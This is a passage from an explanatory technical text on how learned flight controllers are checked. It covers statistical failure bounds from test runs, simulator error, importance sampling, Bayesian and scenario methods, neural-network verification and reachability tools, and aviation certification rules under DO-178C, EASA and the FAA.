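The bound applies to the distribution from which the tester drew the runs. It holds in service only if that distribution matches the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of conditions the system will meet in use. If the wing-leveller passed all 117 runs on the earlier grid of starting states, the formula would give a bound of 2.5 percent. That number would mean little, because the tester spaced the states evenly and an aircraft meets some of them more often than others. Runs from a search for failures can't go into the formula either.

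The unit of counting matters for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini point out that safety-related failures of flight-control systems are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. One hundred flights of ten hours each give 1,000 hours but only 100 landings, which support an upper bound of 3 percent on the probability of failure per landing.

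Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, show how leaving out test cases for a seemingly good reason can make the results misleading. They tested a video compression program on 160 sports clips in five resolutions. If a tester had left out the 1080-line clips because the sample already included higher and lower resolutions, the largest average excess in frame size for one of the program's strategies would have been 25,153 bytes. With those clips included, it was 35,190 bytes.

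### What the simulator's error adds

Most of the runs in a large test are simulated, so their distribution is the simulator's. *Total variation distance* measures how far it is from reality. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. A failure is an event, so if the distance is d,

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + d

If 3,000 clean simulated runs give a bound of 0.001 on the failure probability, and the distance between simulated and real runs is 0.01, the bound for real runs is 0.011, eleven times as high. The real failure probability can be almost as high as this bound. Suppose that one flight in 100 meets a kind of gust that the simulator never produces, and that the controller always fails in it. If the controller also fails in 0.1 percent of all other flights, its real failure probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.01099.

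More simulation does not help much. A million clean runs would cut the simulated part to 0.000003, but the bound for real flights would still be just over 0.01. To reduce d, engineers need evidence about the real world. Ruling out an unknown condition that affects 1 percent of flights takes about 300 real flights in which it does not occur. But 300 real flights without failure support a bound of 1 percent without a simulator. Simulation can improve on that bound only when engineers have other grounds for trusting the simulator, such as well-tested physics.

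The inequality covers the worst case, so it can be far too pessimistic. If the simulator uses a time constant of 0.50 seconds for the aircraft's roll and the true value is 0.51, a simulated flight and a real one will hardly ever follow exactly the same path. The distance measured on whole paths could then be as large as 1, which would make the bound useless. Yet the 0.01-second difference changes a verdict only in runs that come close to the limit. It makes more sense to compare the pass and fail verdicts, or to require a safety margin larger than the likely error in the simulated path.

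### Runs that share a cause

If the tester repeats 30 recorded gust histories 100 times each, with tiny changes to the starting angle, the log will contain 3,000 runs. But if the gusts determine the outcome, there are only 30 independent results, and the bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Counting every time step as a separate test is a more extreme form of this mistake, because each state of the aircraft depends on the one before.

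A controller's memory can also make one test run depend on another, unless the tester clears it between runs or draws its contents from the conditions of use. Mandrioli and Maggio note that testing a system continuously may break independence, and suggest a delay between tests as one remedy. Whether a delay is enough depends on how long traces of the earlier run last.

### Why retraining resets the count

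The formula multiplies by the same probability, 1 − p, for every run, which is correct only if every run tests the same closed loop. Suppose a controller fails on run 2,000, its developers retrain it, and the new version passes 1,000 runs. Those 1,000 passes support a bound of 0.3 percent on the new version's failure probability. Adding the 1,999 earlier passes would give 0.1 percent, but those runs tested a controller with different weights, so they don't guarantee anything about the new one.

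Ordinary software has the same difficulty in a milder form. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A programmer who changes three lines can at least examine what those lines affect, whereas retraining can change every weight in a network, and with them its commands in states unrelated to the failure.

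Developers can reuse the old evidence if they show that the two versions behave alike. If the versions give different verdicts in at most a fraction δ of runs, the new failure probability is at most the old one plus δ. But showing that δ is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 paired runs without a disagreement, which is as many runs of the new controller as a fresh test would need.

Rerunning the old cases still helps catch new mistakes, but it gives no fresh statistical evidence if the developers trained the new controller on those cases.

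Frequent retraining limits how low a failure rate a fleet can demonstrate. A thousand machines running day and night accumulate about 730,000 hours in a month. If their makers retrain the controller monthly, even a failure-free record for the current version supports only an upper bound of about four failures per million hours, which is about 4,000 times the airliner figure.

### Missed failures and flexible stopping

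The formula also assumes that the test oracle notices every failure. If it misses one failure in five at random, the true bound is the calculated one divided by 0.8, so 0.1 percent becomes 0.125 percent. A systematic blind spot does more harm. An oracle that watches the wing-leveller for ten seconds will pass every run in which the wings begin to rock in the eleventh, however many runs the tester adds. (For this reason, among others, a low failure rate in finite runs does not establish stability.)

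Finally, before seeing any results, the tester must decide when to stop. Suppose a tester waits for 3,000 passes in a row, restarting the count after each failure without changing the controller. If the controller fails in 0.1 percent of runs, the tester will eventually get this series, on average after about 19,000 runs and 19 failures. Reporting only the last 3,000 runs would hide all the failures.

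Choosing among controllers has a similar effect. If a company trains 20 controllers, each with a failure probability just over 0.1 percent, and tests each one 3,000 times, it can expect about one to pass every run. If it picks that controller and claims a failure probability below 0.1 percent, the claim is false. Testing the chosen controller again on new runs avoids this problem. Testers who want to look at results as they come in can use confidence sequences, which stay valid whenever the tester stops but generally need more runs for the same bound.

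### Sampling the rare cases more often

An upper bound limits how high a controller's failure probability could be, but estimating that probability requires observed failures. If k of n independent runs fail, the estimate is k/n and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure probability. When p is small, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np). Reducing this relative error to 10 percent requires np = 100, so plain sampling takes about 100/p runs. For a failure probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

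*Importance sampling* makes rare conditions commoner in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws each disturbance sequence x from a new distribution q(x) instead of the true one p(x), and gives each failure a weight:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose each second of flight brings a strong gust with probability 0.01, and the wing-leveller fails exactly when the first three seconds all bring one. Its failure probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. The tester raises the probability of a strong gust in those seconds to 0.5. One run in eight then fails, and the tester weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The average weight over all runs, counting passes as zero, is still one in a million, but about 700 runs are enough for a relative error of 10 percent.

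The saving depends on knowing which conditions lead to failure. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 probability that a run starts with three calm seconds and ends in failure. The new distribution makes calm openings about eight times rarer, so 700 runs have about a 99% chance of missing all of these failures. The tester will then report a failure probability of one in a million, with a small error bar, when the true probability is about one in 10,000.

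The weights are also only correct if p(x) is accurate. If strong gusts occur 2 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the true probability of three in a row is eight times the estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers rarely start from nothing, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine prior belief with test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor's belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

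R(t) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

If the assessor's prior is treated as complete ignorance, the probability that a system will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ failure-free hours, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion more would require a billion failure-free hours first.

A stronger prior helps, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. When a is 1, the controller has an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours, where b is the assessor's estimate before the test and t₀ is the length of the test. To reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor must have started with an estimate of 999,000 hours.

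*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for much less than a full description of belief. In one simple form, the assessor states only a probability θ that the system never fails. The calculation then takes the most pessimistic view compatible with that statement. To find the confidence that the failure probability is at most c, it places all the remaining belief, 1 − θ, just above c, because the bad systems most likely to pass are those that are only slightly too bad. After n clean runs the confidence is at least

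θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − c)ⁿ]

If θ is 0.9, the 95 percent confidence bound is c ≈ 0.75/n, a quarter of the usual value, so 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.025 percent. If θ is 0.5, the bound is 2.9/n, barely better than usual. If θ is 0.95 or more, the assessor has 95 percent confidence before the first run. With θ = 0.9, meeting the airliner requirement still takes about 750 million clean hours.

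The argument now depends on the evidence for θ. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who relies on a development method's past record. If the assessor starts from ignorance and sees n successes in n projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes give 0.9. But counting a project as a success requires knowing that its product reached the required reliability, which is the original problem. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) examine how to check such judgements in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, even when they are intensive and expensive. A probability of 0.9 that a trained network never fails would be especially hard to defend.

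### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach*, which comes from the design of control systems under uncertainty, uses the worst measured value instead of pass and fail verdicts. Suppose the tester records the largest tilt after the third second in each of n random runs, and the worst of these is 1.6 degrees. Let ε be the probability that a new run will be worse than that. For any chosen ε, the probability β of drawing n runs that all miss the worst fraction ε of cases is

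(1 − ε)ⁿ = β

With 3,000 runs and β = 0.05, ε is 0.1 percent, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that at most one run in 1,000 will exceed 1.6 degrees. The equation is the same as before, except that "worse than anything seen so far" replaces "failed". The runs must still be random and independent, but the tester doesn't have to fix the permitted tilt beforehand.

Mandrioli and Maggio compared the approach with two older methods on three programs that adjust themselves while running. Each test was a full run, including the adjustment, so the statistics apply equally to a controller with fixed weights. The older methods were *Monte Carlo* estimation, which they used to average the results of random runs, and *extreme value theory*, which fits a curve to the worst results and extends it to results worse than any observed.

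The first program chooses among unreliable service providers to help chronically ill people at home, and the researchers measured the average number of attempts per request in each of 500 simulated tests. The Monte Carlo estimate settled near 1.45 attempts after 25 tests. Extreme value theory gave a 0.92 percent chance of needing more than 1.9 attempts when the researchers fitted the curve to the 100 worst results, but 0.37 percent when they used the worst 25. The theory provided no rule for choosing between the two. The scenario approach gave a limit of 2.081 attempts, which holds for at least 98 percent of executions with 99.996 percent confidence. This limit was the worst result observed, and it appeared only in test 226; after 225 tests the limit would have been 1.85.

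The video program came with four strategies for choosing the compression settings. By testing each on 160 clips, the researchers could claim ε = 0.03 with β = 0.008. (They also pair ε = 0.01 with β = 0.04, but the formula gives β = 0.20.) They then compared two of the strategies on picture quality. Under extreme value theory, which strategy looked better depended on how many of the worst results they used to fit the curve. Under the scenario approach, the two had similar limits, 0.169 and 0.178, with the same ε, and the engineer still had to choose between them.

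The last program directs city traffic. The researchers ran 300 simulations with its adaptive strategy and 300 without, choosing the journeys and the number of cars (between 800 and 1,200) at random each time. In the worst run of each set, trips averaged 3.02 times their ideal duration with the strategy and 3.06 times without it. The researchers concluded that the strategy brought no relevant benefit. The worst of 300 runs is weak evidence for this, since a strategy could shorten most journeys and leave the worst case unchanged. The limits also hold only for the one map they used.

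Mandrioli and Maggio prefer the scenario approach because it quantifies the confidence that the tests justify. It can do this because, unlike extreme value theory, it does not estimate the probability of results far beyond the worst one seen. Their criticism of Monte Carlo concerns averages of quantities with an unknown distribution. For pass/fail results, the bounds at the start of this section also give an exact confidence.

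### How many trials a learned robot gets

Real robots are slow to test, so the samples are small. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, write that researchers commonly run a learned policy (the trained controller) fewer than 50 times and report the success rate or average score. *Behaviour cloning* means training the controller to imitate human demonstrations. Even 50 successes in 50 runs would support only the claim that the true success rate is above 94 percent.

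Researchers tested their own robot, which had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs with another red object in view and in 38 of 50 runs with other objects that were not red. With 95 percent confidence, the true success rates were at least 3.5 percent in the first setting and 64.1 percent in the second. The second bound is 12 points below the observed rate of 76 percent. Since this gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, halving it would take about 200 runs.

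Vincent and colleagues try to learn as much as possible from each run. The standard bound for success rates is slightly too cautious because the number of successes is always a whole number. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which brings the confidence to exactly 95 percent. As a result, two laboratories that each observe 38 successes in the same number of runs can report slightly different bounds. For scores on a continuous scale, they bound the whole distribution, because the average can be good even when a group of runs is very poor.

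The method was tested in simulation, where it was practical to use 1,000 runs to estimate the true success rate on each of five tasks. For each task, 100 bounds were then calculated from 40 runs each. Depending on the task, 90 to 97 percent of the bounds were correct, and on average they were 8 to 12 percentage points below the true rate.

The same method can compare two policies. Vincent and colleagues took published results for two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, in three settings. They calculated a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each with 97.5 percent confidence. In all three settings RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound, so they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that RT-2 was better.

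A test of whether a controller works across different machines must count the machines separately from the flights. Even if the ten quadrotors that flew with RAPTOR's network had been a random sample of all quadrotors, and every flight had gone well, the network might still fail on up to 26 percent of the others. Thousands more flights on the same ten aircraft would not change that figure.

The bounds also hold only for the surroundings in which the robot was tested, and small changes can matter more than people expect. In the simulated tasks, Vincent and colleagues mainly changed colours. A lime-green can on a beige floor severely degraded one policy's performance, while a blue cube made little difference to another, and the researchers could not explain why.

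## Why testing is the accepted practice

Even thousands of clean runs leave room for rare failures, yet engineers still rely mainly on testing to check trained controllers. The usual argument for this has four premises:

- A frozen controller gives repeatable results.
- Its weights contain no readable design for a reviewer to inspect.
- Nobody can write many of the requirements, above all those on perception, as formulas.
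- Proof tools can handle only restricted networks and plants.

If all four are true, testing is the best evidence available, but this would not mean that regulators require testing or that passing the tests is sufficient.

### Repeatable results

A test case that makes a frozen controller fail on one computer may not make it fail on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between programs that prove or disprove properties of neural networks. The organisers found that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware because of rounding errors. For some inputs, the network broke a requirement on the machine where a tool had found them but met it on the organisers' machine.

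The differences were tiny, and the organisers allowed for them by scoring the contest again with a tolerance of one millionth. A tiny difference can still matter if a network chooses between actions. A collision-avoidance network that recommends the turn with the lowest score can switch from left to right when a score changes in the seventh decimal place, and the two flights then follow different paths.

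The premise is therefore sound if the tester uses the same hardware and software as the aircraft and, for a controller with memory, the same starting memory. But it does not favour testing over proof, because a proof tool also needs a fixed function.

### Weights that nobody can read

In a conventional program, a reviewer can find the line that limits the roll rate and compare it with the requirement. A network has no such line. Many networks are built from the function relu(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The wing-leveller's rule u = −φ could be

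u = relu(−φ) − relu(φ)

or equally

u = 4 relu(−φ/4) − 0.5 relu(2φ)

Two networks with different weights can issue identical commands. When a network has thousands of weights, a reviewer cannot tell by reading them what it will do.

A reviewer can still examine where the weights came from. The European Union's aviation safety agency states in a conference paper (EASA, 2026) that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. A reviewer who checked the origin of the F-15's training data might have noticed the wrong nozzles.

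People cannot read a neural network's weights as they would read a program, but software can analyse those weights to calculate what the network can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) call such methods white-box verification in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers the part of the ARCH-COMP competition on neural network controllers.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

The wing-leveller's requirement is easy to write as a formula, and so are many others on angles, speeds and distances. But no one has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when a picture shows a pedestrian. Testers can instead ask people to label pictures one at a time, which provides a test oracle without a general rule. So the premise does favour testing for perception.

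One partial substitute researchers have found is to require that small changes to a correctly labelled picture leave the network's answer the same. A vision benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe allows each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. This requirement doesn't cover pictures that are not close to a labelled one, and a network's answers can be stable but wrong. The two networks in the first benchmark classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

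Another substitute is to generate the images from a few numbers. In one benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its developers joined the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then check the combined network over ranges of these four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The result applies only to images the second network can generate, and a real taxiway may look different.

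### How a program proves something about a network

A test run checks one input at a time. *Network verification* checks a whole set of inputs at once:

1. Describe the set, for example every roll angle from 0 to 1 degree.
2. Work through the network layer by layer, calculating limits for each neuron's output that hold for every input in the set.
3. Compare the limits on the final output with the requirement. If they lie inside it, the requirement holds for the whole set.
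4. If they do not, look for an actual input that breaks the requirement. If none turns up, split the problem into smaller cases and return to step 2.

The limits must include every possible output, but they are often wider than necessary. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network calculates relu(x) in each of two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. *Interval arithmetic*, the simplest way to calculate limits, uses only the range of each neuron's output, which is 0 to 1. It ignores that the two outputs are equal, so its limits on the difference are 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or −1 and 1.

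The program can tighten these limits by splitting the range of x. With ten equal pieces, the limits for each piece are ±0.1, and with 100 pieces they are ±0.01. A network with five inputs, each split into 100 pieces, would need ten billion boxes, one for each combination of pieces.

Better tools replace the fixed limits with straight lines that depend on x. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) is simply x, so the program calculates x − x and gets exactly 0. The difficulty returns when x runs from −1 to 1, because the graph of relu(x) bends at zero. The program can then use

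αx ≤ relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

where α is any number from 0 to 1. If it treats the two neurons separately, the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0, this can be as large as 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the limit falls to 1/2. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest, adjusts slopes like α automatically to tighten the limits.

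To remove the remaining error, the program splits the problem at the bend. When x is negative, both neurons give 0, and when x is positive, both give x. The difference is exactly 0 in each case, which completes the proof. Combining splitting with calculating bounds is called *branch and bound*.

### Why it can take so long

Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid checking most of these individually because many neurons never change sign within the chosen set of inputs, and good bounds often settle many cases at once.

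Sasaki and colleagues cite a proof that network verification is *NP-complete*. A claimed violation is quick to check, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, without the time growing explosively on the hardest cases. This is because relu networks can encode logical puzzles. If x and y are each 0 or 1, relu(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as a logical "and". Similar small combinations give "or" and "not". Asking whether the whole network can ever output 1 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

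One benchmark in the 2025 contest uses this encoding. Its designer generated 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables, half of them solvable, and turned them into networks. Because the answers are known in advance, the puzzles also expose bugs in the verification tools.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a tool may still be able to verify a particular trained controller. Some controllers have turned out to be fairly easy to verify.

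### From days to two minutes

The best-known example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing an encounter and scores five turn advisories, one of which is "clear of conflict". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

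In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten properties for these networks together with a tool called Reluplex. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit if the intruder is far away and much slower. Four of the ten apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

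Kaulen and colleagues now allow 116 seconds for each problem so that the whole set fits into six hours. The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard exercise, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) shows users of a commercial program how to verify them.

### What the network contests cover

The 2025 contest included networks far larger than the ACAS Xu ones, but a network's size alone is a poor predictor of what a tool can prove about it. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

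| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | A stability condition holds throughout a region |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold across the whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Scores or advisories are correct for a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a picture leave its class unchanged |
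| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Changes to some or all of a picture leave its class unchanged |

Controllers are the smallest networks in the contest, but they have the broadest requirements. A controller needs a guarantee that covers every state it might encounter, while the properties for large image networks cover only small changes to a single image. In the easiest VGGNet-16 problems, only one pixel changes. A network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that any tool proved anything about it.

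α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found violations of another 1,082 on the sixteen benchmarks in the contest's regular track. Progress on harder kinds of network has continued. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists many properties of vision transformers that only one tool proved, typically in under 1.5 seconds.

The contest also allows a rough comparison between proof and sampling. SobolBox, one of the entrants, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 of its results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with none for the winner.

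When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, more of the violations found by other tools counted as valid, and SobolBox's total rose to 437. Some proof tools also did worse, with NeuralSAT's total rising from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20. Proof tools can contain bugs, and their arithmetic may differ slightly from the flight computer's. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

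### Closing the loop

A proof about a network alone does not show that the wings will come level. For that, the tool must include the plant. *Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given set of starts:

1. Choose the starting set, such as all roll angles from 29 to 31 degrees.
2. Use network verification to find limits on the controller's command for every state in the set.
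3. From the equations of motion, calculate a set that encloses every state the plant could pass through before the next command.
4. Take the states possible at the moment of the next command as the new starting set, and return to step 2 until the end of the run.
5. Compare all the sets with the requirement. If they stay inside it, every run from the original starting set passes.

If the computed set crosses the limit, the controller may fail, or the calculation may just have been too loose. The tool can split the starting set into smaller pieces and try again, or simulate individual runs to look for a real failure.

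Looseness is a greater problem here than for a network alone, because each step inherits the excess from the one before. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the aircraft's roll rate follows the command at once and the controller acts ten times a second. Each new roll angle is then

φ(new) = φ + 0.1u, with u = −φ

The true result is 0.9φ, so the tilt shrinks by a tenth at every step. But interval arithmetic adds the ranges of φ and 0.1u. If φ lies between −1 and 1, then 0.1u lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the sum ranges from −1.1 to 1.1, so the calculated range grows by a tenth at every step. After five seconds, the true tilt is at most 0.005 degrees, while the calculated limit is 117 degrees.

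The error arises because the calculation does not keep track of how the angle and the command are related. Most of the tools therefore use both the limits and formulas for how the present state depends on the starting state. In this example, the formula 0.9φ would give the exact answer. With a real network and a nonlinear equation of motion, the formulas are only approximate, and their errors still build up.

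### The 2026 results for closed loops

Sasaki and colleagues applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, and the most complex plants had 12 state variables.

One of these plants was a quadrotor whose controller had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its three position coordinates and three velocities could each start anywhere within 0.4 of zero, and the quadrotor had to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could not prove it, although simulations suggested the controller was correct. JuliaReach succeeded when each of the six ranges was a hundredth as wide, which reduces the volume of the starting set by a factor of 10¹².

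No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, even though its plant has only four state variables. For 40 seconds, the craft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states it calculated grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach proved that the craft stays within the limit only for starting speeds half as large. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit.

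Frequent commands also make a controller harder to verify. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a ten-second run. CORA proved the requirement only after shrinking each starting range to 40 percent of its original width.

The result can depend on the equations used. In one benchmark, an aircraft with a collision-avoidance system made of nine small networks descends towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. The pilot obeys each advisory but may choose how hard to accelerate. When the descent began at 22.5 feet per second and the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, three tools proved that no near collision would occur in the next ten seconds. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, CORA and CROWN-Reach found a near collision.

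The controller's timing can also change the verification result. For a controlled pendulum, three tools proved that the requirement held when the controller issued a command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, could only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Both results may be correct, since they concern different closed-loop systems.

The list of solved benchmarks hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became much faster on some of them. The longest requirement that any tool proved for the full starting set covered 20 seconds. Every controller was a feedforward network, without the kind of memory that RAPTOR's controller has.

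### How far the argument holds

Proof tools still work only for some controllers, but these now include some useful ones. The wing-leveller has two state variables and a ten-second requirement, well within the range these tools have handled. An engineer who stopped after 117 simulated starts would miss the chance for stronger evidence, because a proof would also cover all the starts in between.

Such a proof would hold only for an aircraft with a time constant τ of exactly half a second. An engineer could cover a range of time constants by treating τ as one more state with an uncertain starting value, which is how JuliaReach modelled a constant disturbance in one benchmark. A proof can't cover conditions left out of the equations, such as heavy tanks on the wing tips. Flight tests are still necessary after a proof because they might reveal such conditions.

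Testing is still the best available way to check a whole system that steers by camera, runs for hours or has a plant without reliable equations. Proof tools may still be able to check parts of such a system, and a tester can use them alongside simulation. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If a run fails, CORA confirms the failure with reachability analysis; if none fails, it attempts a proof.

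The argument also leaves out the option of designing a controller that is easier to check. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers for a robot that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way on single states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Designers can also limit what a controller does, as the F-15 team did with its online networks. If neither testing nor proof gives enough confidence, another option is not to use the controller.

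### What certification asks of ordinary software

Regulators also require tests. Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, a standard for airborne software published by the American body RTCA. It sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure would be. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives. At Level D, where the effect would be minor, they must meet 26, and at Level E there are none.

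Developers refine what the aircraft needs from the software into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They review each stage against the one before and record the links between them. They then test the program against its requirements with normal and abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

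DO-178C requires testing as one part of a controlled process. It does not require a failure probability for the software, and it states that testing in general cannot show the absence of errors. A supplement on formal methods allows developers to meet some of the objectives with mathematical proof, so regulators had a way to accept proofs well before anyone could verify a useful neural network.

In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a NASA and Honeywell study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) explain that such safety assurance rules rest on the assumption that people can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. The study concentrates on systems that learn as they run, which undermine all three parts of this assumption. They found it extremely difficult to say how DO-178C would apply to adaptive systems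 in general, but possible for a specific system, and they worked through the standard's objectives for one example.

### Where learned weights do not fit

A frozen network fits this scheme better than one that keeps learning during operation, because a tester can predict its output for any single input. Most of the difficulty is in the specification.

A programmer who writes a limit of 20 degrees per second can trace it to a requirement, but no requirement specifies that a particular network weight should be −0.31. Training produced that value because, together with all the other weights, it reduced the error on the training data. The lowest level of the design is therefore the set of weights itself, and checking the code against it shows only that the programmer copied the numbers correctly.

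DO-178C allows developers to keep data such as configuration tables in separate files and verify them separately. They could treat a network's weights this way, but they would still need a requirement for each value to meet. The F-15 team instead specified the permitted error of the whole network. This works when engineers already have a table of correct answers, as the team did for its aerodynamic data, but they have no such table for a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator.

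### Europe's proposed rules

EASA has responded by adding evidence about data and training to the usual evidence about software. Its 2023 roadmap sorts AI systems into four levels. Level 0 systems process information without influencing decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention in real time. A wing-leveller that a pilot supervises would probably be Level 2.

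EASA's main guidance is its concept paper for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Issue 2, from March 2024, developed the idea of *learning assurance*, a controlled process that covers the data and training as well as the software. EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026.

Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and unsupervised learning (from data without such answers). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation.

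The conference paper, written for a September 2026 meeting, gives an idea of what EASA expects. Developers should define the conditions in which the system is meant to work and show that their data represent those conditions. They should verify that the model performs well on new data and copes with disturbances, with evidence for normal, abnormal and borderline cases. They should also control changes to the system and link all this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment.

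Testing would supply much of this evidence, though the list also allows proofs. Many trained controllers learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. EASA still listed this method among the emerging technologies to be discussed at its own AI conference that month.

### Learned systems and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that learn offline ("learned AI") from those that learn online ("learning AI"). It is a plan for developing methods, not a set of approval rules, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience.

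SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation, set up a joint group to draft ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The group started with the easier case, limiting the first version to models that finish training before use.

A frozen controller suits regulators because they can examine it together with its data, test results and any proofs, and require a new assessment if the weights change. If a controller keeps learning, part of the evidence would have to come from the learning rule and from limits on what that rule may change.

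EASA does not treat evidence gathered before a system is in use as sufficient, even for a frozen controller. Its suggested questions for developers include how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour during use, and whether a person could realistically take over. Neither DO-178C nor the conference paper specifies how many passed runs would be enough.

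## Why passed tests do not establish stability

Passing any number of test runs does not prove that a closed loop is stable unless the tester knows something about the loop beyond the test results. The main reason is that stability is defined over more starting states and longer times than any test can cover.

### Three definitions

Let x be the state of the closed loop measured from its intended value, and |x| its distance from that value. For the wing-leveller, x consists of the roll angle and the roll rate, and x = 0 means that the wings are level and not rolling. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, gives the standard definition. The intended state is *stable* if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance η > 0 such that

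|x(0)| < η implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0

In other words, however close to level the aircraft has to stay, it will stay that close forever if it starts close enough.

*Asymptotic stability* also requires that every run starting close enough to x = 0 approaches x = 0 over time. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop approaches x = 0. If this region includes every possible state, the loop is *globally* asymptotically stable.

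Three simple rules for the wing-leveller, with the usual time constant of half a second, behave differently under these definitions:

- With u = −φ, the wings return to level from any start, so the loop is globally asymptotically stable.
- With u = 0, the roll dies out but nothing corrects the tilt. An aircraft that starts 1 degree from level stays there, so the loop is stable but not asymptotically stable.
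- With u = +φ, almost any tilt grows, eventually doubling about once a second, and the loop is unstable.

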